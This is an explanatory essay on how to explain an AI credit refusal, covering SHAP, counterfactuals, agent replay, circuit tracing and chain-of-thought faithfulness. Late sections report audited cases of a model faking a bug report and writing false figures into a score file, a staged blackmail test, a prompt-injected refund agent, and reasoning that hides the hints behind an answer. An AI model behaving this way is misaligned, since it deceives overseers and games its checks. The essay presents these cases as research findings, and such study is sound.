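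Removing either the missed payment (−0.30) or the short history (−0.20) would have got this applicant the loan, so the larger share doesn't make the missed payment the real reason for the refusal. Without the missed payment she scores 0.60, and without the short history she scores 0.50, which is just enough. If the lender had required 0.55, only removing the missed payment would have helped. If it had required 0.65, removing just one of the two wouldn't have been enough. The shares are the same in all three cases because they describe the score and don't depend on the cut-off. A lender that wants to tell people what would have changed the decision has to work that out separately.

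The shares also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The first calculation compared her with someone who had neither problem. Compared with someone who also has a short address history but has never missed a payment, she scores 0.40 lower. The missed payment accounts for all of that difference, and the short history gets no share because both people have one. SHAP normally starts from the average score of a population, which gives different shares again. The last row below assumes a population in which the four kinds of applicant are equally common.

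| Compared with | Starting score | Share of missed payment | Share of short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither problem | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Someone with only a short history | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Someone with only a missed payment | 0.50 | 0 | −0.30 |
| The average of all four kinds | 0.50 | −0.175 | −0.125 |

All the rows correctly describe the same refusal. Lipton's point about Jones and Smith, that something two people have in common can't explain the difference between them, also applies to these numbers, so shares without a stated comparison are close to meaningless. A lender that wanted to hide the role of address history could compare the applicant with other people who had recently moved. Lenders should therefore have to state the comparison along with the shares, and preferably choose it before anyone complains.

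### A refusal in Finland

A man in Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender automatically refused him, although he had no record of payment defaults. It had scored him on his sex, first language, age and place of residence, using statistics about other people in the same groups, without looking at his own income or finances. The man learned that the lender would have accepted him if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish instead of Finnish. In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found that this was discrimination and prohibited the practice, with a conditional fine of €100,000.

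The facts about what would have changed the result exposed the problem. Neither a replay nor a trace would have shown that his sex was enough to decide the outcome.

The case also shows how a true counterfactual could have hidden the discrimination. The lender might have been able to tell him that it would have accepted him at a different address, and he could have confirmed this without learning that his sex played a role. Wachter and colleagues warn that a nearest change that leaves race alone doesn't show that race was irrelevant, although one that includes a change of race does show that race affected the decision. In their law-school experiment, the nearest changes for Black students included changing their race to white, while those for white students left race as it was, even though the same network had scored everyone. Someone who suspects discrimination should therefore ask the lender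 to change only the protected characteristic. Even then, the other factors may carry much of the same information, and Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are a better way to uncover systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

### When an explanation says anything about the model

An applicant told that £45,000 would have been enough will assume that £46,000 would have been too. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied mathematically when an explanation supports such conclusions.

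Günther and colleagues start with everything an outsider knows about the model, which may be only that it belongs to some large family. Learning an applicant's score rules out every model that would have given her a different one, and an explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if the models that remain are less flexible as a group than the group was before the explanation. They measure flexibility by assigning random labels to a set of data points and checking how well the best model in the group can fit them, a quantity known as Rademacher complexity. An explanation that only repeats the score is completely faithful but not informative, because it rules out no further models.

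The results below concern families of decision trees, which score people using a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and families of smoother functions. The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions used to score any one person.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP shares | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| The slope of the score at the applicant's data | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
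| A counterfactual that a search happened to find | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth, and functions whose score changes at a limited rate, if the new score is given too |
| A counterfactual that is certain to be the nearest | | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions |

The proofs depend on how freely a complicated model's outputs can vary. Such a model could approve someone at £45,000 and refuse the same person at £46,000, so a single successful change doesn't establish what would happen at any other income. SHAP uses much more of the model's behaviour, but its shares depend only on the average score and the scores of people who have at least one value in common with the applicant. A deep enough tree can therefore score everyone else in almost any way without changing the shares.

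A counterfactual known to be the nearest is more informative because it shows that no smaller change would have reversed the refusal. But in practice, the programs that produce counterfactuals search near the applicant's data and stop when they find one that works, so they don't guarantee that it is the nearest.

Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that present methods could be suitable for auditing, regulation or other high-risk uses. They suggest that developers could make them suitable by also disclosing that the model is simple in the relevant way, or by guaranteeing that the explanation changes little for similar applicants. Other researchers have raised practical doubts, including that attribution methods often give conflicting results and that dishonest providers can manipulate them.

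An applicant may object that she cares only about her own refusal and has no wish to reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that nobody can formally judge a method of explanation from isolated cases. That is a fair point about methods, but it is a weaker answer when someone has actually tested a single counterfactual. The Finnish lender would have accepted the man if he had been a woman, and that was true and important however the scoring system treated everyone else. Günther and colleagues' result does rule out treating such a statement as a description of the lender's general policy. It doesn't measure how much information an explanation carries, so a bank can't use it to work out how simple a model has to be for its explanations to be useful.

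### Which step made the difference

When an agent is involved, the steps it took could have been different, as could the file. The agent might have sent the credit bureau a customer number instead of a name, or the model might have written a more favorable assessment. People who investigate agents therefore also want to know which step, if done differently, would have changed the output.

The easiest method is to have a person or a language model read the trace and name the step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that a reader can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. Their example comes from a collection of safety tests in which attackers hid instructions in material that agents read. Replies from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks they could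 classify, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the classified tasks, so the first figure doesn't show that such replies are especially dangerous. After adjusting for other differences between the tests, they found no clear difference between outside services and local files.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) changes one step of an agent's run and lets the agent continue from there. In Shah's example, a customer messages a support agent, telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but it only carries out the decision made in the previous step.

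Shah's program can change an agent's run in five ways. It can resample the agent's action at a step from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's output, edit what the agent had read up to that point, or switch to a different model for the rest of the run. Each continuation involves random draws, so the program repeats it many times and reports how much the probability of the bad outcome changed, with a margin of error.

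An agent's output can depend on where a claim appears in the material it reads. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave language models the same wrong claim, word for word, either as part of the models' own reasoning or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. Moving the claim between these roles raised the models' correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the loan case, an investigator might therefore want to vary both the content of a statement about the missed payments and where it appeared.

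Shah relies mainly on drawing an action again, but the agent then also makes its later decisions again. If it repeats the order lookup, the refund may disappear only because the later decision came out differently, and the refund would be wrongly attributed to the harmless lookup. Shah deals with this by choosing the latest step at which a new draw still detectably changes the outcome, the "point of commitment".

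Two steps can also cause a failure jointly, and Shah divides the blame between them with Shapley's method. One test used an artificial chain that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The figures correspond to each step going wrong in 30% of fresh draws, and both in 9%. Because the original run had failed, redrawing both steps would reduce the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09, a drop of 0.91. Redrawing only one and keeping the other as it was would reduce it by 0.70. Adding the two single-step effects gives 1.40, which is more than the 0.91 to be divided. Shah estimated the two steps' shares at 0.44 and 0.45, and found almost no share for a third step that played no part.

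*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a different test. A language model proposes several corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. This is useful to engineers who want to repair an agent, but a late step might count as responsible even if nothing went wrong there, because correcting it could make up for an earlier mistake.

The evidence for Shah's method is still limited. Shah checked it on artificial chains with known answers, and the demonstrations used imitation tools that had no effect on the outside world. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that Shah gives no figure for how closely the replays match the original runs, and one of their experiments shows why that matters. They saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times from the same random seed. The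 restored copies always matched each other, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The saved states did not record how far the original run had got in its sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every copy matched the original. The final results had matched even before this fix, so comparing only those would not have revealed the problem. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and nobody has measured how much such errors would change a real agent's behaviour.

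### An idle step that scores like the decisive one

Mahale found a more basic difficulty with drawing steps again, using a chain of four steps simple enough to work out by hand. The first and third steps are idle, each producing a random 0 or 1 that nothing uses. The second step is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieval 90% of the time and returns the other value otherwise. The result is the average of the retrieval and the tool call. In the run under investigation, both were 1, so the result was 1.

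The table gives the average change in the result when an investigator redraws each step.

| Step | Later steps get fresh randomness | Later steps reuse their original randomness | Later steps frozen at their original actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Idle | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3. Idle | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, the idle first step gets the same value as the retrieval. Redrawing the idle step also reruns the retrieval, which now returns 0 half the time. The average result falls from 1 to 0.5, as it does when the investigator redraws the retrieval directly. Mahale proves that the two values are equal on every run of this chain, so more data wouldn't separate them.

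The effects of the idle step and the retrieval do differ when every later step reuses its original random number. Redrawing the idle step then changes nothing, because the retrieval and the tool call both stay at 1. Redrawing the retrieval gives 0 half the time. The tool call then copies the 0 and the result falls to 0, for an average change of −0.50 across all redraws. The last column shows how much of this change the retrieval causes directly. With the tool call frozen at 1, a retrieval of 0 lowers the result only to 0.5, for an average change of −0.25. The other −0.25 passes through the tool call.

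Reusing the random numbers also has a flaw. On about one run in ten, the tool call's random number makes the tool call 0 when the retrieval is 1, and 1 when the retrieval is 0, so the result is 0.5 either way. The retrieval affects the result both directly and through the tool call, but these effects cancel out, and its measured effect is exactly zero, the same as for an idle step. Freezing the tool call reveals the direct effect of 0.25.

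The cancellation is exact only because the retrieval and the tool call count equally towards the result. Mahale tried five other weightings and found no exact zeros. Nobody knows how often real agents come close to this situation, but an investigator can't take a zero as proof that a step did nothing.

Redrawing a step can also show zero effect because the step comes out the same way every time. Suppose the bank's model writes the same damning assessment whenever it receives this file. Redrawing the assessment will never change the score, even if the score depends heavily on it. To measure the effect, the bank would have to force a different assessment and see what score followed.

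Mahale then compared Shah's rule with selecting the step that had the largest effect under reused randomness, using 60 runs of the chain. Shah's rule selected the tool call every time, because that was the last step at which a new draw could change the result. The other method selected the retrieval on 52 runs. On the remaining eight, the retrieval's two effects had presumably cancelled out.

Mahale treats neither answer as an error, because the measures have different purposes. Shah's rule identifies where the result became inevitable, while the other measure identifies the step whose action made the difference. In the loan case, the result may have stayed open until the model produced the score, since another draw might have given 61 instead of 54. But if the agent had fetched the wrong woman's credit file, replacing it with the right one could show that the file made the difference. A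 bank that looked only for where the result became inevitable would have its engineers work on the scoring step while the agent kept fetching the wrong files.

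## The computation inside the model

When the bank changes the applicant's file and sees the score move, it learns that the missed payments mattered, but not how the model used them. Many interpretability researchers don't count that as an explanation. They want the causal path: which parts of the network responded to the missed payments, what those parts passed on, and how that led to a score of 54. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, a true mechanistic explanation has to cover both how a model represents a piece of information and how later parts of the network use it to complete the task.

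### Processes and mechanisms

Wesley Salmon gave this view its best-known philosophical form in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984). For Salmon, explaining an event means tracing the processes and interactions that produced it, and a law that only lets someone predict the event isn't enough. He proposed that a causal process, unlike something that only looks like one, carries forward a mark made on it. If a moving car scrapes a wall, the scratch is still there a mile down the road, but if the car's shadow runs over a post, the shadow bends and then recovers its shape.

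Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver shifted the emphasis to organised systems in "Thinking about Mechanisms" (2000). In their account, a mechanism consists of entities and activities, organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end condition. To explain how one nerve cell signals to another, for example, a biologist names the parts of the cell involved and describes what each does, in order. They also allow for sketches, which are unfinished explanations with gaps where investigators know that something happens but can't yet say what.

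A neural network computes every number from earlier numbers, so anyone with the weights and the input could print out every step from the credit file to the score. But the printout would consist of billions of multiplications, and nobody could read it. Researchers therefore have to redescribe the steps in units that people can understand.

### How researchers make an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the most developed method. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that contributed to one output token and how they influenced each other.

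A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, and layers of artificial neurons process the information at each position. The neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

The researchers first replace the neurons with a more readable substitute, a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. They train it to reproduce the output of the neuron layers using units called features. The training penalises both inaccurate copying and too much feature activity, so that only a few features are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the word "digital". For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, the largest substitute had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

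They then fit the substitute to one prompt. Wherever the substitute differs from the original, they add the difference back as an "error node", a correction that nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position draws from the others. The adjusted substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. Since the researchers forced this agreement, it is not evidence that the two work the same way.

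With attention frozen, the influence of one active feature on another becomes simple arithmetic:

influence of s on t = a<sub>s</sub> × w<sub>s→t</sub>

Here a<sub>s</sub> is the activity of feature s, and w<sub>s→t</sub> is the strength of its connection to feature t. In an invented example, a "missed payment" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to an "unreliable borrower" feature, so it contributes 1.5. If a "steady income" feature contributes −0.6, the total is 0.9, and "unreliable borrower" becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

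Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections in the graph, so a program prunes it to keep the parts that most influence the output. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain. The researchers label each feature by reading texts that activate it, and they group similar features by hand.

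The graph describes the substitute model. To test whether the original model works the same way, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model, usually by flipping the sign of their activity. If the graph is right, features further along the path should change, and those on parallel paths should mostly stay the same. The test resembles Salmon's mark, since the researchers change the process at one point and look for the change downstream.

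### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which the model correctly completes with 95. The graph shows several paths running in parallel. One path approximates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. Another uses only the last digits, leading from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5". There is also a path of intermediate precision. The results combine near the end of the network. A sum that is near 92 and ends in 5 should be 95, because 85 and 105 are further away.

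The paths pass through "lookup" features, which respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The network has to detect these combinations before it can represent their sum, because a feature adds up what it receives and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature were active for both 1+4 and 2+3, since both make 5. The totals for 1+3 and 2+4 consist of the same four contributions in different pairs, so at least one of them would also pass the threshold, and the feature would be active for a wrong sum.

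The researchers then suppressed each group of features in turn.

| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6", from 36 | The last-digit path shuts down, the size path stays mostly intact, and the model answers 98 |
| "Ends in 9", from 59 | The last-digit path shuts down, the size path stays mostly intact, and the model answers 91 |
| Rough size of either number | The size path weakens, and the last-digit path is unaffected |
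| Lookup for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | The likely answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| "Sum ends in 95" | The likely answers spread over a wider range |

One would expect the answer 98 if the model had added 9 to itself for the last digit and kept the tens. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The interventions are good evidence that the model handles size and last digit separately, but weaker evidence about how each path computes its result.

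Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the model also uses the same lookup feature in text that is not an arithmetic exercise. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who saw only the citation would probably not guess that the model had added anything. Asking the model how it did the original sum would not have revealed the lookup either, because it claimed to have carried the one.

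Other researchers have found a similar division of labour by different methods. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that some parts of a model approximate the size of the answer while others work out properties such as whether it is even. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and report that they represent numbers as points on a helix and combine them by a procedure like turning the dial of a clock. Ameisen and colleagues regard these findings as broadly consistent with their own, although some of the features they found, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit the clock description. The accounts agree much more on what the model computes than on which units should be used to describe it.

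### A case closer to the loan

Unlike addition, a credit assessment usually has no correct answer. Lindsey and colleagues also traced a medical judgement, which is more like the bank's problem. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. When asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, the model answered "visual disturbances".

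In the graph, the patient's details led to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and those features led to its other symptoms. The pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure. Other features represented a competing diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the competing diagnosis.

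The prompt doesn't contain the word "preeclampsia". A lender could have good reason to look for unstated conclusions like this one. For example, a model might infer an applicant's ethnic origin from her name and address, and score her partly on that. The lender could find out whether the name affected the score by changing it in the file, but would need to look inside the model to find out what it had inferred from the name.

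Lindsey and colleagues stress that this was a single textbook case and that it does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

### How much the graphs leave out

The published examples are the successful ones. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

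Some of the loss comes from the substitute. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, its reconstruction error was 21.7% on the researchers' scale. When the researchers ran a smaller research model's substitute without corrections, it ranked the same next token first as the model did in half of the test cases, which left out tokens that were easy to predict. Error nodes can also hide the source of a response. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error node.

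Freezing attention leaves a different gap in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model in what year the Second World War ended and offered three choices, with 1945 as option B. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because of a feature marking B as the correct option. It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, which is the interesting part. A graph of the loan score could have the same gap if the decisive step was attending to one line of the credit file rather than another.

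Inactive features can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and which familiar names switch off. To explain a confident wrong answer, a researcher has to know why those features were inactive, but the graphs normally include only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues found the inactive features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". The bank could similarly compare the applicant's file with an altered copy. Data scientists run this kind of test without looking inside the model, but it would also help show which internal features to examine.

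The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the lookup feature for "6 plus 9" meant "ends in 5", even though researchers can check an addition feature against every possible pair of two-digit numbers. They expect labelling to be harder in less tidy subjects, and different analysts may choose different labels.

Understanding the circuits also takes human labour, which Anthropic put at a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. The bank's instructions and the credit file could run to thousands of words, and the assessment would need a separate graph for every token. Since the model wrote the assessment before the score, a graph of the score might lead directly to the remark about eleven months in the job, and someone would then have to trace why the model wrote that remark. A graph can explain the probability the model gave to 54,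 but not why the random draw produced 54 rather than 61.

### Unspoken words

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, introduced the "Jacobian lens", a way of looking inside a model that takes much less work. It turns the model's internal state at a given layer into a ranked list of the words that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later on.

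To build the lens, the researchers measure how a small change at one layer affects the last layer, and average the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ</sub>

Here h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the model's state for a token at layer ℓ, which is a list of numbers, and h<sub>final</sub> is the state at the last layer for the same token or a later one. Averaging separates what a state generally tends to make the model say from its effect in one particular text. To read a state, the researchers multiply it by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and apply the model's final step, which converts internal numbers into a score for every token. They compute J<sub>ℓ</sub> once per layer and don't need to train a substitute network.

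The lens can reveal intermediate steps that the model never writes down. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers includes "spider". When the researchers swapped the internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In the same kind of test on 50 questions with one unspoken step, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the intermediate results 21 and 42 and then the answer, 49, reached the top of the list at successively later layers.

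But a word can appear on the list without affecting the output. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. It then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had been on the list during that task too. So if the lens showed "unreliable" while the bank's model was scoring the applicant, the bank would still need to test whether the word affected the score.

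Anthropic says that most of what a model does, including fluent writing and simple recall, doesn't depend on the activity the lens picks out. Gurnee and colleagues can't predict which tasks do depend on it, so nobody knows whether scoring a loan would. The lens also picks out only concepts with one-token names, and it doesn't show how they relate to each other. A list with "payments", "missed" and "brother" wouldn't show whose payments they were. To find which earlier features caused a particular output, Gurnee and colleagues still point to attribution graphs, which they regard as complementary to the lens. Outsiders can try the lens on open models, and Hugging Face's blog post *J-Space* works through a small example.

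Gurnee and colleagues came closest to explaining a disputed output when they applied the lens to transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one transcript, the model failed to find a bug in some software, then inserted a fake one and reported it as real. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the verb "add", before any word suggesting deception appeared in the text. In another, the model edited a file of scores when it was supposed to improve the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures.

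These readings are suggestive, but the company that built the model also chose and interpreted the transcripts, and the model's actions had already revealed the deception. The main account of these sessions lists the words that appeared without testing whether they contributed to the behaviour. The paper does report such a test for a different case, a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the scenario. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but after the researchers suppressed such words, it did so in 13 of 180. Its recognition that the scenario was staged was therefore one cause of its restraint. An applicant who disputes a score would need equally strong evidence about her own file.

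### Whether a mechanism answers the applicant

Even if the provider traced the loan score perfectly and sent the applicant a graph with every feature labelled, she could follow each connection and still not know why the bank refused her.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam illustrated the general point in "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975) with a square peg slightly less than an inch wide. The peg fits through a square hole an inch wide but not through a round hole an inch across. Someone could in principle deduce this from the position of every particle in the peg and the board, but Putnam thought the deduction would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. The useful explanation is that the peg and board are rigid and the peg is too wide at the corners for the round hole. This would also be true of a peg made of another rigid material.

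Defenders of mechanisms reply that a mechanism doesn't have to be described at the lowest level. In "Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks" (2021), Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed a way to test higher-level descriptions. An investigator writes a simple causal model with a few named variables and proposes which part of the network corresponds to each. The simple model counts as a causal abstraction if changing a variable in it has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

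For the loan, the simple model might be that missed payments lower an estimate of the applicant's reliability, which combines with income to determine the score. The investigator runs the network on the applicant's file and on a copy without the missed payments. She then takes the activations thought to represent reliability from the second run and inserts them into the first. If the simple model is right, the score should rise as if the applicant had never missed a payment, while income still counts as before. The investigator would repeat this with many pairs of files, including pairs that differ in both missed payments and income.

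Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had it name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the simple model, the city determines the state and the state determines the capital. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A reader can understand this result without knowing what a transcoder is.

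The reply is good, but it makes the explanation less complete than Salmon's ideal. The graph for the Dallas prompt also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, and the simple model omits it. A network also may not contain one part for each concept people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Similarly, an "unreliable borrower" variable might consist of dozens of features that vary from file to file, and someone would have to decide which to include.

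The investigator must also restrict how the variables may correspond to parts of the network. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in "The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" (2025) that with flexible enough correspondences, even language models with random weights, which can't do the task, can pass the test perfectly.

A very high-level description of the computation may also add little to what the bank already knew. "The missed payments lowered her score" is a causal abstraction of the network, but the bank could have established it by editing her file and rerunning the model. Looking inside the model is worth the effort when the intermediate step is itself in dispute, for example if the applicant suspects that the model inferred her ethnic origin.

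### Keeping the weights

All of these methods need the original weights and input, as a replay does. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs, but it is for open-weights models, which anyone can download. The library, *circuit-tracer*, also needs transcoders already trained for the model, and training them can be expensive.

A bank that runs an open-weights model on its own computers can keep the weights along with the full input, but one that rents a model over the internet can keep only the input. If the provider retires the model before the applicant complains, the bank can get a trace only if the provider has kept the weights and agrees to produce one.

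## The model's own stated reasoning

Reading what the model wrote takes a minute, while tracing the computation behind one loan score would require the original weights and many hours of skilled work. Developers who supervise agents usually start with this text, and METR's investigators relied heavily on it to work out why OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. On the view that such text explains the output, the bank has accounted for the refusal once it produces the written reasoning that led the model to a score of 54.

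A model's "reasoning" can mean two things. One is the chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer. In the loan case, this is the assessment and any hidden "thinking" text before it. The other is an explanation that the model gives when someone asks about the score afterward. The assessment may be part of the cause of the score, because the model computed the score from text that included it, but a later explanation can't be, because the model had already produced the 54.

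The assessment may have contributed to the score, but the model could also have computed the score almost entirely from the credit file. The bank can test this by rewriting the assessment to praise her eleven months in the job, keeping the credit file the same, and running the scoring step again. Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran similar tests on Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks.

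### What the model can still reach

If the bank asks for an explanation in the same conversation, right after the score, the model can use more than the visible text. When it processes a new token, its attention layers draw on internal results from earlier tokens, including those of the credit file and the assessment. The bank's question doesn't change these results, because each token's results depend only on that token and the ones before it. If an "unreliable borrower" feature was active while the model wrote the assessment, some sign of it may still be available to the model.

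Even then, the model can't access some information. Within the network, results pass from lower layers to higher ones, and they can return to lower layers only through the text, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The model therefore can't look up the probabilities that its last layer gave to 54 and 61, only the token that the software picked. It also can't inspect its own weights or training data.

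Eighteen months later, the internal results are gone because they existed only in the server's working memory. If the bank pastes the assessment into a new conversation, the model computes new results from that paragraph alone, without the system prompt or the credit file. If the bank runs the original weights on the complete original text, the server will recompute the same results, apart from rounding differences.

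### When the text has to carry the work

The best argument for trusting written reasoning is that a model sometimes needs it to solve the problem. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does when multiplying two long numbers on paper. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on hard enough tasks, some of the reasoning must appear in the text. They expect people to be able to read it, because models learn from human language.

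They distinguish this necessity from a tendency to think out loud, which models also show on easy tasks and which could disappear. They don't claim that all of the reasoning is visible, since a model could write down the innocent steps and compute the incriminating ones internally.

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues, makes a similar distinction between reasoning as computation, where the model needs the text to reach its answer, and reasoning as rationalisation, where it could have answered without it.

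The bank could test whether the model needed the written assessment by scoring the applicant's file many times with one and many times without. If the scores are similar, the model didn't need it, which seems likely for a file with only a few relevant facts. Similar scores wouldn't prove that the assessment had no influence on the score of 54, but they would mean that the model didn't have to write down its real reasons to reach that score.

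For tasks that do require written reasoning, one set of results looks very good. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) accept that faithfulness can't be measured directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. They instead measured readability, meaning whether a person could follow the text, and completeness, meaning whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reasoning of five models on hard exam questions and puzzles they had solved correctly. The models scored between 97% and 99.9% for readability and between 95% and 99.4% for completeness.

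But a complete argument isn't necessarily the one the model used. The bank's model could write a complete, flawless argument leading from eleven months in the job to a score of 54, even if the missed payments had decided the score.

### Planted hints

Researchers can catch some of these omissions with a hint test, which works like deleting the missed payments from the loan file. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches its answer to that option, the hint presumably caused the change, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

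In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to prompts. In some prompts, the position of the right answer followed a pattern across the worked examples. In others, an authority supposedly favoured one answer. These cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' written explanations gave other reasons.

The 2025 Anthropic paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested whether reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, acknowledge hints that change their answers. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation is not evidence of its honesty.

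*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Young counted acknowledgements of the hints in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", and three other language models judged the texts in which it found none.

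| What the hint claimed about the wrong option | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata listed it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic marking system expected it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
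| Someone had got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The definition makes a large difference in the professor row. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified it as relying on the professor's view only about half the time. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

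DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure for a model of the same name. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A bank quoting a faithfulness rate for its model would therefore have to say which hints and which judge produced it.

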